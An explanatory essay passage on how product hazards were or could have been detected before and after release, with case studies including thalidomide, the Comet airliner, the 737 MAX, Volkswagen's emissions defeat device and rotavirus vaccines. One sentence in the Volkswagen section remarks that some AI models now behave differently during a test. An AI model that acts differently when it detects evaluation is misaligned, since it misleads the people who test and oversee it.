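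In RFC 706, Postel identified the missing control and proposed a remedy that resembles later blacklists. He also mentioned sources that were "simply annoying". But he did not describe how mass use would make unwanted advertising profitable, by combining a huge audience with almost free delivery. By 1999 Hambridge and Lunde were calling spam "a monumental problem" in *DON'T SPEW*. Commercial spam was largely a product of scale, and RFC 706 is poor evidence that anyone foresaw it in 1975. A 1984 memo in the same series, on network congestion, came closer to predicting a hazard of scale.

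### How often warnings are wrong

People mostly look for old warnings after a disaster, so the ones they find are a selected sample. These warnings can show that a particular hazard was foreseeable, but not how often warnings of the same quality turn out to be right.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 well-known hazards, all cases in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. They include radiation, with injuries reported in 1896; asbestos, with a credible warning from 1898; and the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs, with a warning from 1974. The editors had also asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. The second volume, from 2013, was meant to fill that gap.

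*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner in that volume, examines 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts, though most came from a few works, and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

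Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had considered only part of the risk, or the precaution had created a risk of its own. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not stop regulators from taking justified precautions.

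Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticised the original version of the study. He argued that many uncertain risks counted as real under its criteria, for example because assumed exposures were treated as evidence of danger and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. This could explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm can leave out warnings that were wrong. They excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though large studies found no such link. The 88 cases are also a selected sample, drawn largely from authors who were looking for overreaction, so the four false alarms among them do not imply a 5% error rate for warnings. To measure that rate, researchers would have to collect warnings before anyone knew the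 outcomes and then follow all of them.

One of the four accepted false alarms shows that a well-reasoned warning can still be wrong. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, killing one. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine, and the programme caused some deaths.

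### What makes a warning usable

A plausible warning may be wrong, so before release it is mainly useful for deciding what to test. It has to include a specific mechanism, such as lead dust in street air or a handle that closes without its pins. A general statement that a new fuel might be unhealthy gives a tester nothing to measure. The warning must also come before release, or at least before most of the harm, for anyone to act on it in time.

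The third requirement is a check that could show whether the warning is correct. For the DC-10 door, someone had to push hard on a handle. In the swine flu case, one adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The centre's director and a few colleagues rejected the idea because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. Waiting would have shown that the alarm was false, but in a real epidemic many people would have fallen ill before the vaccine reached them.

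A slow poison is harder to test, and speakers at the 1925 conference argued over how to do it. Francis Patterson, the head of industrial hygiene at Pennsylvania's Department of Labor and Industry, asked where doctors would get clinical evidence if nobody could sell leaded petrol. Henderson and Haven Emerson, a public health expert at Columbia University, answered that researchers could run a large experiment, supplying it to many garages and examining the workers, without resuming sales nationwide.

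## Laboratory and certification tests that missed what they could have found

Some hazards went undetected even though a test on a few animals, one fuselage or three cars would have shown them. The makers of the drug thalidomide, the Comet airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars all ran tests before selling their products and got good results. But each set of tests differed from ordinary use in an important way. In ordinary use, pregnant women took the drug, airlines flew fuselages that had not been overloaded beforehand, pilots faced several alarms at once, and drivers turned the steering wheel.

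### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in November 1957. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, the drug was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe. Many women took it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide* (Kim and Scialli, 2011) puts the number of children born with malformed limbs at about 10,000. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961.

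The claim that thalidomide was safe rested largely on how much of it a mouse could survive. According to Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* (2002), doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill mice, while 300 milligrams per kilogram of phenobarbitone, an older sedative, killed half of them. But Grünenthal's researchers never measured how much thalidomide reached the blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, suggested in 1960 that the drug might seem harmless because the body absorbed so little of it. He later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal sold for children, and found it highly toxic.

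Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale. The suppliers later argued that companies did not normally run such tests at the time, but Botting cites a counterexample. In a study published in 1954, researchers fed meprobamate, another sedative, to rats for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the newborns. One example doesn't prove that the practice was common, but it does show that researchers had used the method on a similar drug.

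Doctors discovered from their own patients that thalidomide harms unborn babies. In May and June 1961, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar limb malformations at a Sydney hospital and traced them to the drug. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz reached the same conclusion in Germany that November. McBride reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, whereas about 1.5% of all babies have some congenital abnormality. At a rate of 20%, 14 such pregnancies have a 95% chance of including at least one affected baby. The hazard was clearly not rare, though it would have been wrong to expose pregnant women to the drug to find it.

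After the withdrawal, Somers gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits, and in April 1962 he reported that their young had deformed legs. His dose of 150 milligrams per kilogram was much higher than a patient's, but he later saw the same effect at 30. Even at the larger dose, the peak blood concentration was only three times that in patients.

Botting concludes that more extensive animal testing before thalidomide's launch could have avoided the disaster. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* takes the opposite view. It cites a review of later experiments on about 10 strains of rat, 15 strains of mouse, 11 breeds of rabbit and many other animals, in which thalidomide caused birth defects "only occasionally". Mice are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits and non-human primates, according to the Society of Toxicology's *The Tragedy of Birth Defects* (2018). In *Tumour-incidence in progeny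 of thalidomide-treated mice*, mice injected daily before and throughout pregnancy had no malformed young. Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, still doubted in April 1962 that thalidomide was to blame, partly because rats had not shown comparable malformations.

Botting blames many of the negative results on poor technique. Thalidomide breaks down quickly in water unless the solution is fairly acidic, so some researchers probably gave their animals only inactive breakdown products. Laboratory animals often eat deformed young overnight, before anyone sees them. In rats, the drug also tended to kill embryos rather than deform them, and about 20 papers in the two years after its withdrawal reported smaller litters.

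These explanations are plausible, but they don't show that a rat study in 1957 would have worked. A company that copied the meprobamate study might have found only healthy pups in somewhat small litters, and attributed the litter size to chance. A test on pregnant rabbits would probably have revealed the defects clearly. Grünenthal had already given rabbits the drug for 30 days, about the length of a rabbit's pregnancy, so using pregnant ones would have cost little more. The original tests did not include pregnant animals, so they could not have revealed birth defects in any species. *Beyond Body Weight*, a recent review of how researchers predict human doses from animals, overlooks this when it attributes the disaster to the resistance of the rodents in those tests.

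Thalidomide was therefore a foreseeable hazard, but only if it was tested in the right animal. Regulators responded by requiring companies to test for birth defects in two species, including one non-rodent. This requirement would probably have revealed the hazard of thalidomide, but Kim and Scialli say it is unclear whether routine use of a second species has improved testing in general.

### The Comet airliner

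The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and its cabin pressure was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than the pressure outside. Each flight stretched and relaxed the cabin once. Metal that easily bears a load once may crack after thousands of repetitions, a process called fatigue.

British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested sections of the Comet's cabin at twice the working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), both the company and the regulator believed a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue in service.

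Engineers began to doubt that assumption in mid-1952. In July 1953, de Havilland applied the working pressure about 16,000 more times to the front section of cabin it had already overloaded. Some sources give 18,000 cycles because they include an earlier series of 2,000. The metal eventually cracked at the corner of a window, but the company considered the margin ample because it expected a Comet to make only about 10,000 flights.

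On 10 January 1954, a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC grounded its Comets while engineers modified every part they suspected. They did not suspect fatigue in the cabin, because de Havilland's test seemed to have ruled it out. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet, with 900 pressurised flights, crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

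The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre, then put the fuselage of a third Comet, which had made 1,230 pressurised flights, into a large water tank. Engineers filled the cabin and the tank together so that the weight of the water would not distort the structure. They then pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight, and bent the wings to imitate gusts. Because water hardly compresses, the cabin could tear open without a violent explosion, and engineers could see where the crack began. If they had pressurised the cabin with air, the blast would have equalled that of a 500-pound bomb.

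The cabin split from the corner of a window after 1,830 cycles in the tank, or 3,060 counting the earlier flights. A fishing boat later recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof, which had signs of fatigue at the corner of an aerial window. The court concluded that fatigue had caused the Elba crash. It could say only that the Naples crash might have had the same cause, because salvage there was impossible, the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955).

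De Havilland's section had lasted so much longer largely because the overpressure tests had strengthened it, through a process called cold-working:

1. At working pressure, the stress at the edge of a window corner was probably over 40,000 psi, far higher than in most of the skin. The alloy breaks at about 65,000 psi.
2. At twice the working pressure, simple proportion would put the stress above 80,000 psi. But the metal at the corner did not break. It stretched slightly and permanently, and the surrounding metal took up more of the load.
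3. When the pressure fell, most of the skin sprang back to its original size. The stretched metal at the corner was now slightly too large for its place, so the skin around it squeezed it.
4. Each later cycle had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull the corner apart. The peak stress was therefore lower than in a new cabin, and cracks took longer to form.

Kobayashi and Terada's *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea* attributes the longer life to the leftover compression, an effect the court called "at any rate a partial explanation". No Comet in service had undergone the same overload, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. De Havilland had also closed the open end of its test section with a stiff wall close to the windows, which may have changed the stresses there. Supposedly identical structures can also differ at least ninefold in how many cycles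 they survive.

Another experiment shows how much the details of a test matter. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (1962), Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris repeatedly pressurised a different Comet fuselage but did not bend its wings. The first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles, and cracks grew about a quarter as fast as in the RAE's earlier test. They concluded that the usual simplifications in a fatigue test make a structure seem to last longer than it does.

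| Fuselage | Pressure cycles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, previously overloaded | 18,000, including the earlier 2,000 | Failed at a window corner |
| Third Comet, in the RAE's tank | 3,060 | Failed at a window corner |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 | Broke up in flight |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 | Broke up in flight, possibly from the same cause |
| Later test with cabin pressure only | 5,248 | First visible crack |

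Inspecting aircraft in service would have been a poor substitute for the right test. Atkinson and colleagues estimated that the cabin had used up about 90% of its life by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long.

The right test was to repeatedly pressurise a complete cabin that had never been overloaded. This was feasible by 1953, since de Havilland was already running a fatigue test and mainly lacked a fresh specimen. In 1954, the RAE began its tank test less than two months after deciding on it. It is less clear whether anyone should have thought of the test before the Comet entered service. Engineers already tested wings under repeated loads, but they had not yet realised that pressure cabins needed the same kind of test.

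Testing even one fresh Comet cabin would probably have been enough to reveal the danger. At the inquiry, a lawyer asked P. B. Walker, the RAE's head of structures, what safe life he would have given the Comet based on the tank result. Walker answered, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all", the Press reported in *Comet Inquiry* (1954).

De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, had known that overloading might lengthen a test specimen's life, but thought the margin was large enough to allow for it. The court considered this reasonable given what engineers then knew, and found nobody negligent. A hazard can therefore be discoverable even if nobody is legally to blame for missing it. According to the FAA, British rules from July 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete pressure cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

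### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At steep angles to the oncoming air, the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which adjusted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a false reading from that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

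Boeing's engineers tested in a simulator what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. They moved the tail as MCAS would and judged that pilots could cope, assuming that a crew would notice within seconds, correct the movement and, if necessary, cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing therefore rated the failure as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". American rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a higher rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

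The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not simulated the sensor failure. In a real aircraft, a false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Pilots had to find the cause among these signals, and most did not know that MCAS existed because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

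The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to cut power to the tail motor. In December 2018, it estimated that without a design change, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. This estimate, which a US House committee made public a year later, assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the fault correctly. Fifteen crashes over several decades is about one every two or three years, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing all 157 people on board.

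The 99% figure had little support. When the FAA made its estimate, two crews were known to have faced the fault in flight, and one of them had crashed. The reminder to pilots might have improved the odds, but nobody could have inferred a 1% failure rate from two flights.

Boeing or the FAA could have gathered better evidence without more flights by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator, feeding in a false sensor reading and letting all the alarms sound. If one crew in ten would have lost control, a trial with 30 crews would have had a 96% chance of showing at least one loss of control. According to the House committee's final report in 2020, Boeing had a warning from its own simulator in 2012, when a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic.

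Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once each time the angle becomes too high. Before the MAX returned to service, regulators had airline pilots from several countries, with varying levels of experience, try the new procedures in a simulator.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Official exhaust tests used to take place in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers and a driver following a published sequence of speeds. Using the same sequence for every car made results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise. Regulators assumed that a car that controlled its exhaust on the rollers would do much the same on the road.

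From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software, known as a defeat device, that checked for signs of an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the signs included steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When they matched the official test, the car fully controlled its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. On the road, it used weaker controls and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

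Repeating the laboratory test on more cars, or with more precise instruments, would have produced the same clean result. Owners could not have noticed the problem either, since the extra gas was invisible and the cars drove well. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Years of mass use exposed millions of people to the pollution without revealing its source.

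In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW and drove them on ordinary roads in and around Californian cities, and took one of the Volkswagens to Seattle and back. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had paid for the study, hoping to show that diesel cars could meet strict American limits in everyday driving. The BMW mostly met them. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test on rollers.

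Three cars were enough because the effect was so large, and because the researchers could compare each car's road results with its own laboratory results. High emissions on the road did not alone prove cheating, since a faulty part or a steep hill could also raise them. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update. Californian regulators then tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after the EPA threatened to withhold approval of its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device.

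Regulators could have run this test before approving the cars. In 1998, seven manufacturers of truck engines settled American charges that their engines met the limits in the official test but not on the motorway. The settlement led to road measurements of trucks, for which the West Virginia researchers helped develop portable equipment. A regulator in 2009 therefore had the instruments and a precedent for suspecting that an engine might behave differently during a test, as some AI models now do. By 2011, the European Commission's research centre had also found that diesel cars emitted several times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

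Since September 2017, the European Union has required manufacturers to measure the emissions of new car models on the road as well as in the laboratory. Traffic, weather and hills vary from drive to drive, which makes the results harder to compare between cars but also makes it harder for software to detect that a car is being tested.

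## Counting harm across large populations

Tests on three cars were enough to expose Volkswagen's software. Researchers may need to count cases among hundreds of thousands of users to detect a drug side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 and resembles an illness people also get without the drug. They rely mainly on insurance claims, reports from doctors and patients, and health records that link a patient's treatment to later diagnoses.

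### Reports, claims and health records

A spontaneous report is an account of suspected harm that someone chooses to send to a manufacturer or regulator. In the United States, anyone can report a reaction to a vaccine to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which is run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Such systems cover every user and can pick up harms nobody had thought to look for. Singh and Loke (2012) write in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* that about two thirds of the FDA's major drug safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous reports.

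The number of reports R depends on three quantities:

R = N × r × s

where N is the number of users, r the share of them who suffer the harm, and s the share of those cases that anyone reports. A regulator who receives 20 reports knows only R. The reports could come from 20,000 users of whom 1 in 1,000 fell ill, if doctors reported every case. They could equally come from 20 million users of whom 1 in 100,000 fell ill, if doctors reported a tenth of the cases. Even a regulator who knew N and s would still lack a control group to show how many people would have fallen ill anyway.

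Insurance claims show which members received a drug and which later went to hospital, so researchers can compare the rate of hospital admission among those who received the drug with the rate among other members. But clerks enter the diagnosis codes to get bills paid, and the codes are often wrong. Health records linked to the claims add test results and medical history, which help researchers check the diagnosis.

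Another weakness of both claims and records is that people who take a drug differ from people who don't. In Singh and Loke's example, doctors tend to prescribe metformin early in diabetes and to keep rosiglitazone and pioglitazone for patients whose diabetes is poorly controlled. In a simple comparison, some heart disease caused by advanced diabetes would therefore look like an effect of the later drugs. Random assignment prevents this in a trial. The practical difference may be modest, since trials and observational studies gave statistically compatible estimates of harm in 93% of 58 comparisons that Singh and Loke cite. That is only mildly reassuring, because estimates of rare harms are often so imprecise that almost any two are compatible.

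### RotaShield

The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine for infants against rotavirus, on 31 August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and at the time killed about 600,000 young children a year worldwide, though only about 20 in the United States. The worry was that the vaccine could cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Most infants recover fully with prompt treatment, but some need surgery and a few die.

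Researchers had already seen this illness in 27 trials of RotaShield and similar candidate vaccines, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The rates were:

vaccine: 5 ÷ 10,054 = 5.0 per 10,000 infants

placebo: 1 ÷ 4,633 = 2.2 per 10,000 infants

The difference is 2.8 per 10,000, but it rests on six cases, five of them in vaccinated infants. Since 68% of the infants had received a vaccine, at least five of six cases would occur in that group by chance about 39% of the time. The manufacturer nevertheless listed intussusception on the label as a possible side effect, and the committee that advises CDC on vaccines asked for surveillance after licensing. The five vaccinated infants in the trials had all fallen ill after a second or third dose, whereas most of the later cases followed the first.

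By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by the start of June. Before the vaccine, about 51 in every 100,000 infants in New York went to hospital with the illness each year, so the number to expect by chance in the week after a dose was

1,500,000 × (7 ÷ 365) × (51 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 15

VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June. CDC knew that doctors report only some cases, so it compared this figure with those from two groups in which researchers had searched hospital records for every case. The VAERS count alone would have made the vaccine look harmless or even slightly protective. The rates below are calculated from the counts in CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*.

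| Source | Doses given | Cases within a week of a dose | Rate per 100,000 infants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAERS, whole country | 1.5 million | 11 | 38 |
| Kaiser Permanente, northern California | 16,627 | 1 | 314 |
| Minnesota | about 53,000 | 3 | 292 |

The two active searches gave rates about eight times as high as the voluntary reports did, and about six times the normal rate. But these rates were based on four infants, and neither result was statistically significant on its own. CDC recommended postponing the vaccine anyway. It expected better data within months, and the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm.

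Investigators then ran a case-control study in 19 states, comparing the vaccination records of more than 400 infants who had had intussusception with those of healthy infants. This is much quicker than following a million infants until some fall ill. The workshop report *Intussusception, Infection, and Immunization* (Kombo, Gerber and colleagues, 2001) gives the preliminary result that the odds of intussusception were 25 times higher three to seven days after a first dose. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) estimates one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, or roughly 1 to 2 per 10,000.

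This estimate shows how incomplete the early reports were. Even if the 1.5 million doses had gone to only 500,000 infants, three each, the vaccine would have caused 50 to 100 extra cases, but VAERS had only 15 cases in early July 1999. Publicity also changes what doctors report. By December, VAERS had 99 cases, although CDC had recommended stopping vaccination in the meantime.

The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, 14 months after it was licensed. The withdrawal prevented further injuries but also ended the vaccine's protection against rotavirus. The National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision* estimated that about 15 American children a year would have died with the vaccine in use, 5 or 6 of them from bowel obstructions it caused. Without it, rotavirus would have killed about 30. CDC explained that doctors could prevent most severe complications of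 rotavirus by giving fluids by mouth. That argument was much weaker in poor countries, where treatment was harder to get.

### The successor vaccines

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when the RotaShield results came in, and it decided to look for intussusception before applying for a licence. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), written mostly by Merck employees, describes the trial, called REST. It enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries and took four years. Staff phoned or visited each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose and completed follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.

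Merck knew from RotaShield which illness to count and when to expect it, but its statisticians expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants in the trial if its own vaccine was harmless. They simulated the trial thousands of times to test its stopping rules. The trial stopped early in 85% to 91% of simulations of a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk, and a harmless vaccine passed in 94%. The standard for passing was loose, since the final data only had to rule out a more than tenfold increase in risk.

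RotaTeq passed its trial, as did GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix in a trial of similar size. But studies in Australia and Mexico later found a small excess of intussusception cases, mostly in the week after the first dose. An American study of 787,000 RotaTeq doses found no significant increase, so the FDA commissioned a larger study using insurers' data. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013) analysed 1.28 million doses of RotaTeq, including 508,000 first doses.

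Their main method used each infant as its own control:

1. They searched the claims for infants diagnosed with intussusception, then asked for the medical records. Of the 267 records they obtained, only 124, or 46%, confirmed the diagnosis.
2. They counted confirmed cases 1 to 7 days after a first dose, when the vaccine might be responsible, and 22 to 42 days after it, when it probably was not. There were five cases in the first period and three in the second.
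3. The second period is three times as long, so the daily rate was five times as high just after vaccination.
4. Intussusception becomes more common as infants grow during these months, which makes the later period look worse than it should. After correcting for age, they estimated that the first week carried 9.1 times the normal risk.

The analysis compares each infant only with itself, so lasting differences between families, such as income or inherited disease, cannot distort the comparison. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2.2 to 39, because there were only eight cases, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers combined several less favourable assumptions. Their main estimates were 1.1 to 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses, about a tenth of RotaShield's excess.

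Estimates from the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil range from about 1 to 6 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, while studies in sub-Saharan Africa have found no increase. *The Apparent Lack of the Risk of Intussusception Immediately After Rotavirus Vaccination* also reports no increase among Japanese infants. The CDC estimates that the vaccines may cause 40 to 120 cases a year in the United States and still recommends them.

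Mass use of RotaShield thus turned a vague suspicion into a hazard that companies could test for, though doing so took a trial of 70,000 infants. A similar trial would probably have caught the hazard in RotaShield, but before 1999 few companies would have paid for one on the basis of only six cases. If the remaining risk is an excess of 1.5 per 100,000 in the week after the first dose, a trial to detect it would need about 680,000 infants in each group by the usual sample-size formula, roughly 20 times as many as in REST.

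Few products get even a trial as large as REST. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 9,772 for vaccines, 1,787 for medicines against common diseases and 333 for medicines against rare ones. By the rule of three, a harm that occurs in none of 333 people could still affect nearly 1 in 100. The median for all new medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, so doctors and regulators now learn a larger share of what they know about a new medicine after its release.

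### Blood clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

Some harms are too rare for any trial to detect. In February 2021 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after a trial in which about 22,000 people received it. In April, American health agencies paused its use because of six reports of harm among nearly seven million doses. The patients had blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. By March 2022 the agencies had confirmed 60 cases of clotting with low platelets, or about 3 per million doses, and nine of the patients had died.

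At that rate, a trial of 22,000 vaccinated people has about a 7% chance of including at least one case, and it would need more than 900,000 for a 95% chance. One volunteer did develop such a clot, but a single case could hardly show whether the vaccine caused it. The company paused the trial to investigate, found too little evidence to blame the vaccine, and resumed.

Six reports prompted a pause in 2021, while 15 reports about RotaShield had looked like chance, because the background rates were so different. Bowel obstructions happen to infants every week, but brain clots and low platelets almost never occur together. Doctors were also alert to the combination because European regulators had just linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also used a modified adenovirus to carry genetic material into cells.

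### Vioxx

Randomised trials of ordinary size revealed the danger of Vioxx, a painkiller Merck began selling in 1999. The drug is therefore a bad example of a hazard that only mass use could reveal, though it is often cited as one.

In the VIGOR trial, which Merck published in November 2000, about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen, for a median of nine months. The trial showed that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, as Merck had hoped. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, including three that the published article left out, compared with 4 on naproxen. If both drugs had carried the same risk of heart attack, a result at least this unfavourable to Vioxx would have occurred by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

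Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results alone could not refute this. But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents only about a quarter to a third. There was also a plausible way for Vioxx to cause heart attacks, since studies from around the time of its launch had found that drugs of this type suppress prostacyclin, which helps to prevent clots.

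The APPROVe trial gave clear evidence that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. About 2,600 people took either Vioxx or a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients per year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, or about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

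The heart risk of Vioxx was foreseeable by the feasibility test, because Merck could have run the VIGOR trial before release. The trial enrolled fewer people than many vaccine trials and lasted less than a year. Health records were useful mainly for measuring the damage. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues used the records of Kaiser Permanente members to estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

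Singh and Loke describe a similar episode with pioglitazone. In a large trial that ended in 2005, 14 patients on the drug developed bladder tumours, compared with 6 on placebo. The investigators discounted the 11 tumours that appeared within a year, arguing that the drug could not have acted so fast. Singh and Loke included them, removed one benign tumour from the placebo group and found that the risk was 2.8 times as high on pioglitazone as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 7.85. They call this conclusive proof, which is too strong for an interval that begins so close to 1. But animal studies had linked pioglitazone to bladder cancer before its approval, and patients received no warning for nearly five more years.

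### Firestone tyres

In 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the American insurer State Farm, looked into a claim about a Firestone tyre whose tread had peeled off. He searched the insurer's files and found 20 similar claims going back to 1992, many involving the Ford Explorer, a sport utility vehicle that could roll over when a tyre failed. In July he emailed the list to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, which took no action.

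NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on failures of Firestone tyres and drivers began sending in complaints. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres that August. NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths in the United States.

State Farm was better placed than the regulator to notice a pattern, even though twenty-one claims among millions of tyres may not look alarming and treads sometimes peel off other makes too. It insured about a fifth of American cars and received claims from drivers who would never have thought to write to a government agency. It could also have compared Firestone's failures with those of other brands. Firestone had received injury and damage claims itself, but judged the quality of its tyres mainly from those customers returned under warranty.

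The treads usually separated after several years of use, most often in hot states, so this was partly a delayed hazard. The federal endurance test dated from 1968 and used new tyres. Testing tyres after several summers on cars in Arizona might have revealed the problem sooner, though the first such tyres would have been available only years after the launch. Most of the avoidable delay came after the evidence arrived by email in July 1998. In October 2000, Congress passed a law requiring vehicle and tyre makers to send NHTSA regular data on claims, complaints and warranty repairs.

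### Safety warnings after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, measured how often regulators learn of serious risks after approving a drug. They followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted 123 safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and 59 public safety notices. These events affected 71 medicines, or 32%. The first event for each affected medicine came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

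The 32% figure is a share of medicines, so it doesn't measure how many hazards were undiscoverable before release. It also counts the FDA's decisions, which can come long after the first evidence. For example, Vioxx was approved two years too early to be included, but it would have counted as a withdrawal five years after approval. A boxed warning may also give more prominence to a risk that doctors already knew about.

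Some of the other risks might have appeared in larger or longer trials that companies could have afforded. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, the researchers told The Hospitalist. Later safety events were about twice as common among medicines that the FDA approved on preliminary evidence of benefit, and among those it approved close to its deadline. This suggests that some of the risks could have been found earlier, although these medicines may also differ in other ways.

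The 32% could also be too low a measure of what testing misses, because it excludes harms nobody has noticed yet. Downing told Brennan (2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*) that the analysis could not show whether regulators were identifying the right number of events, and that they might be able to identify them sooner.

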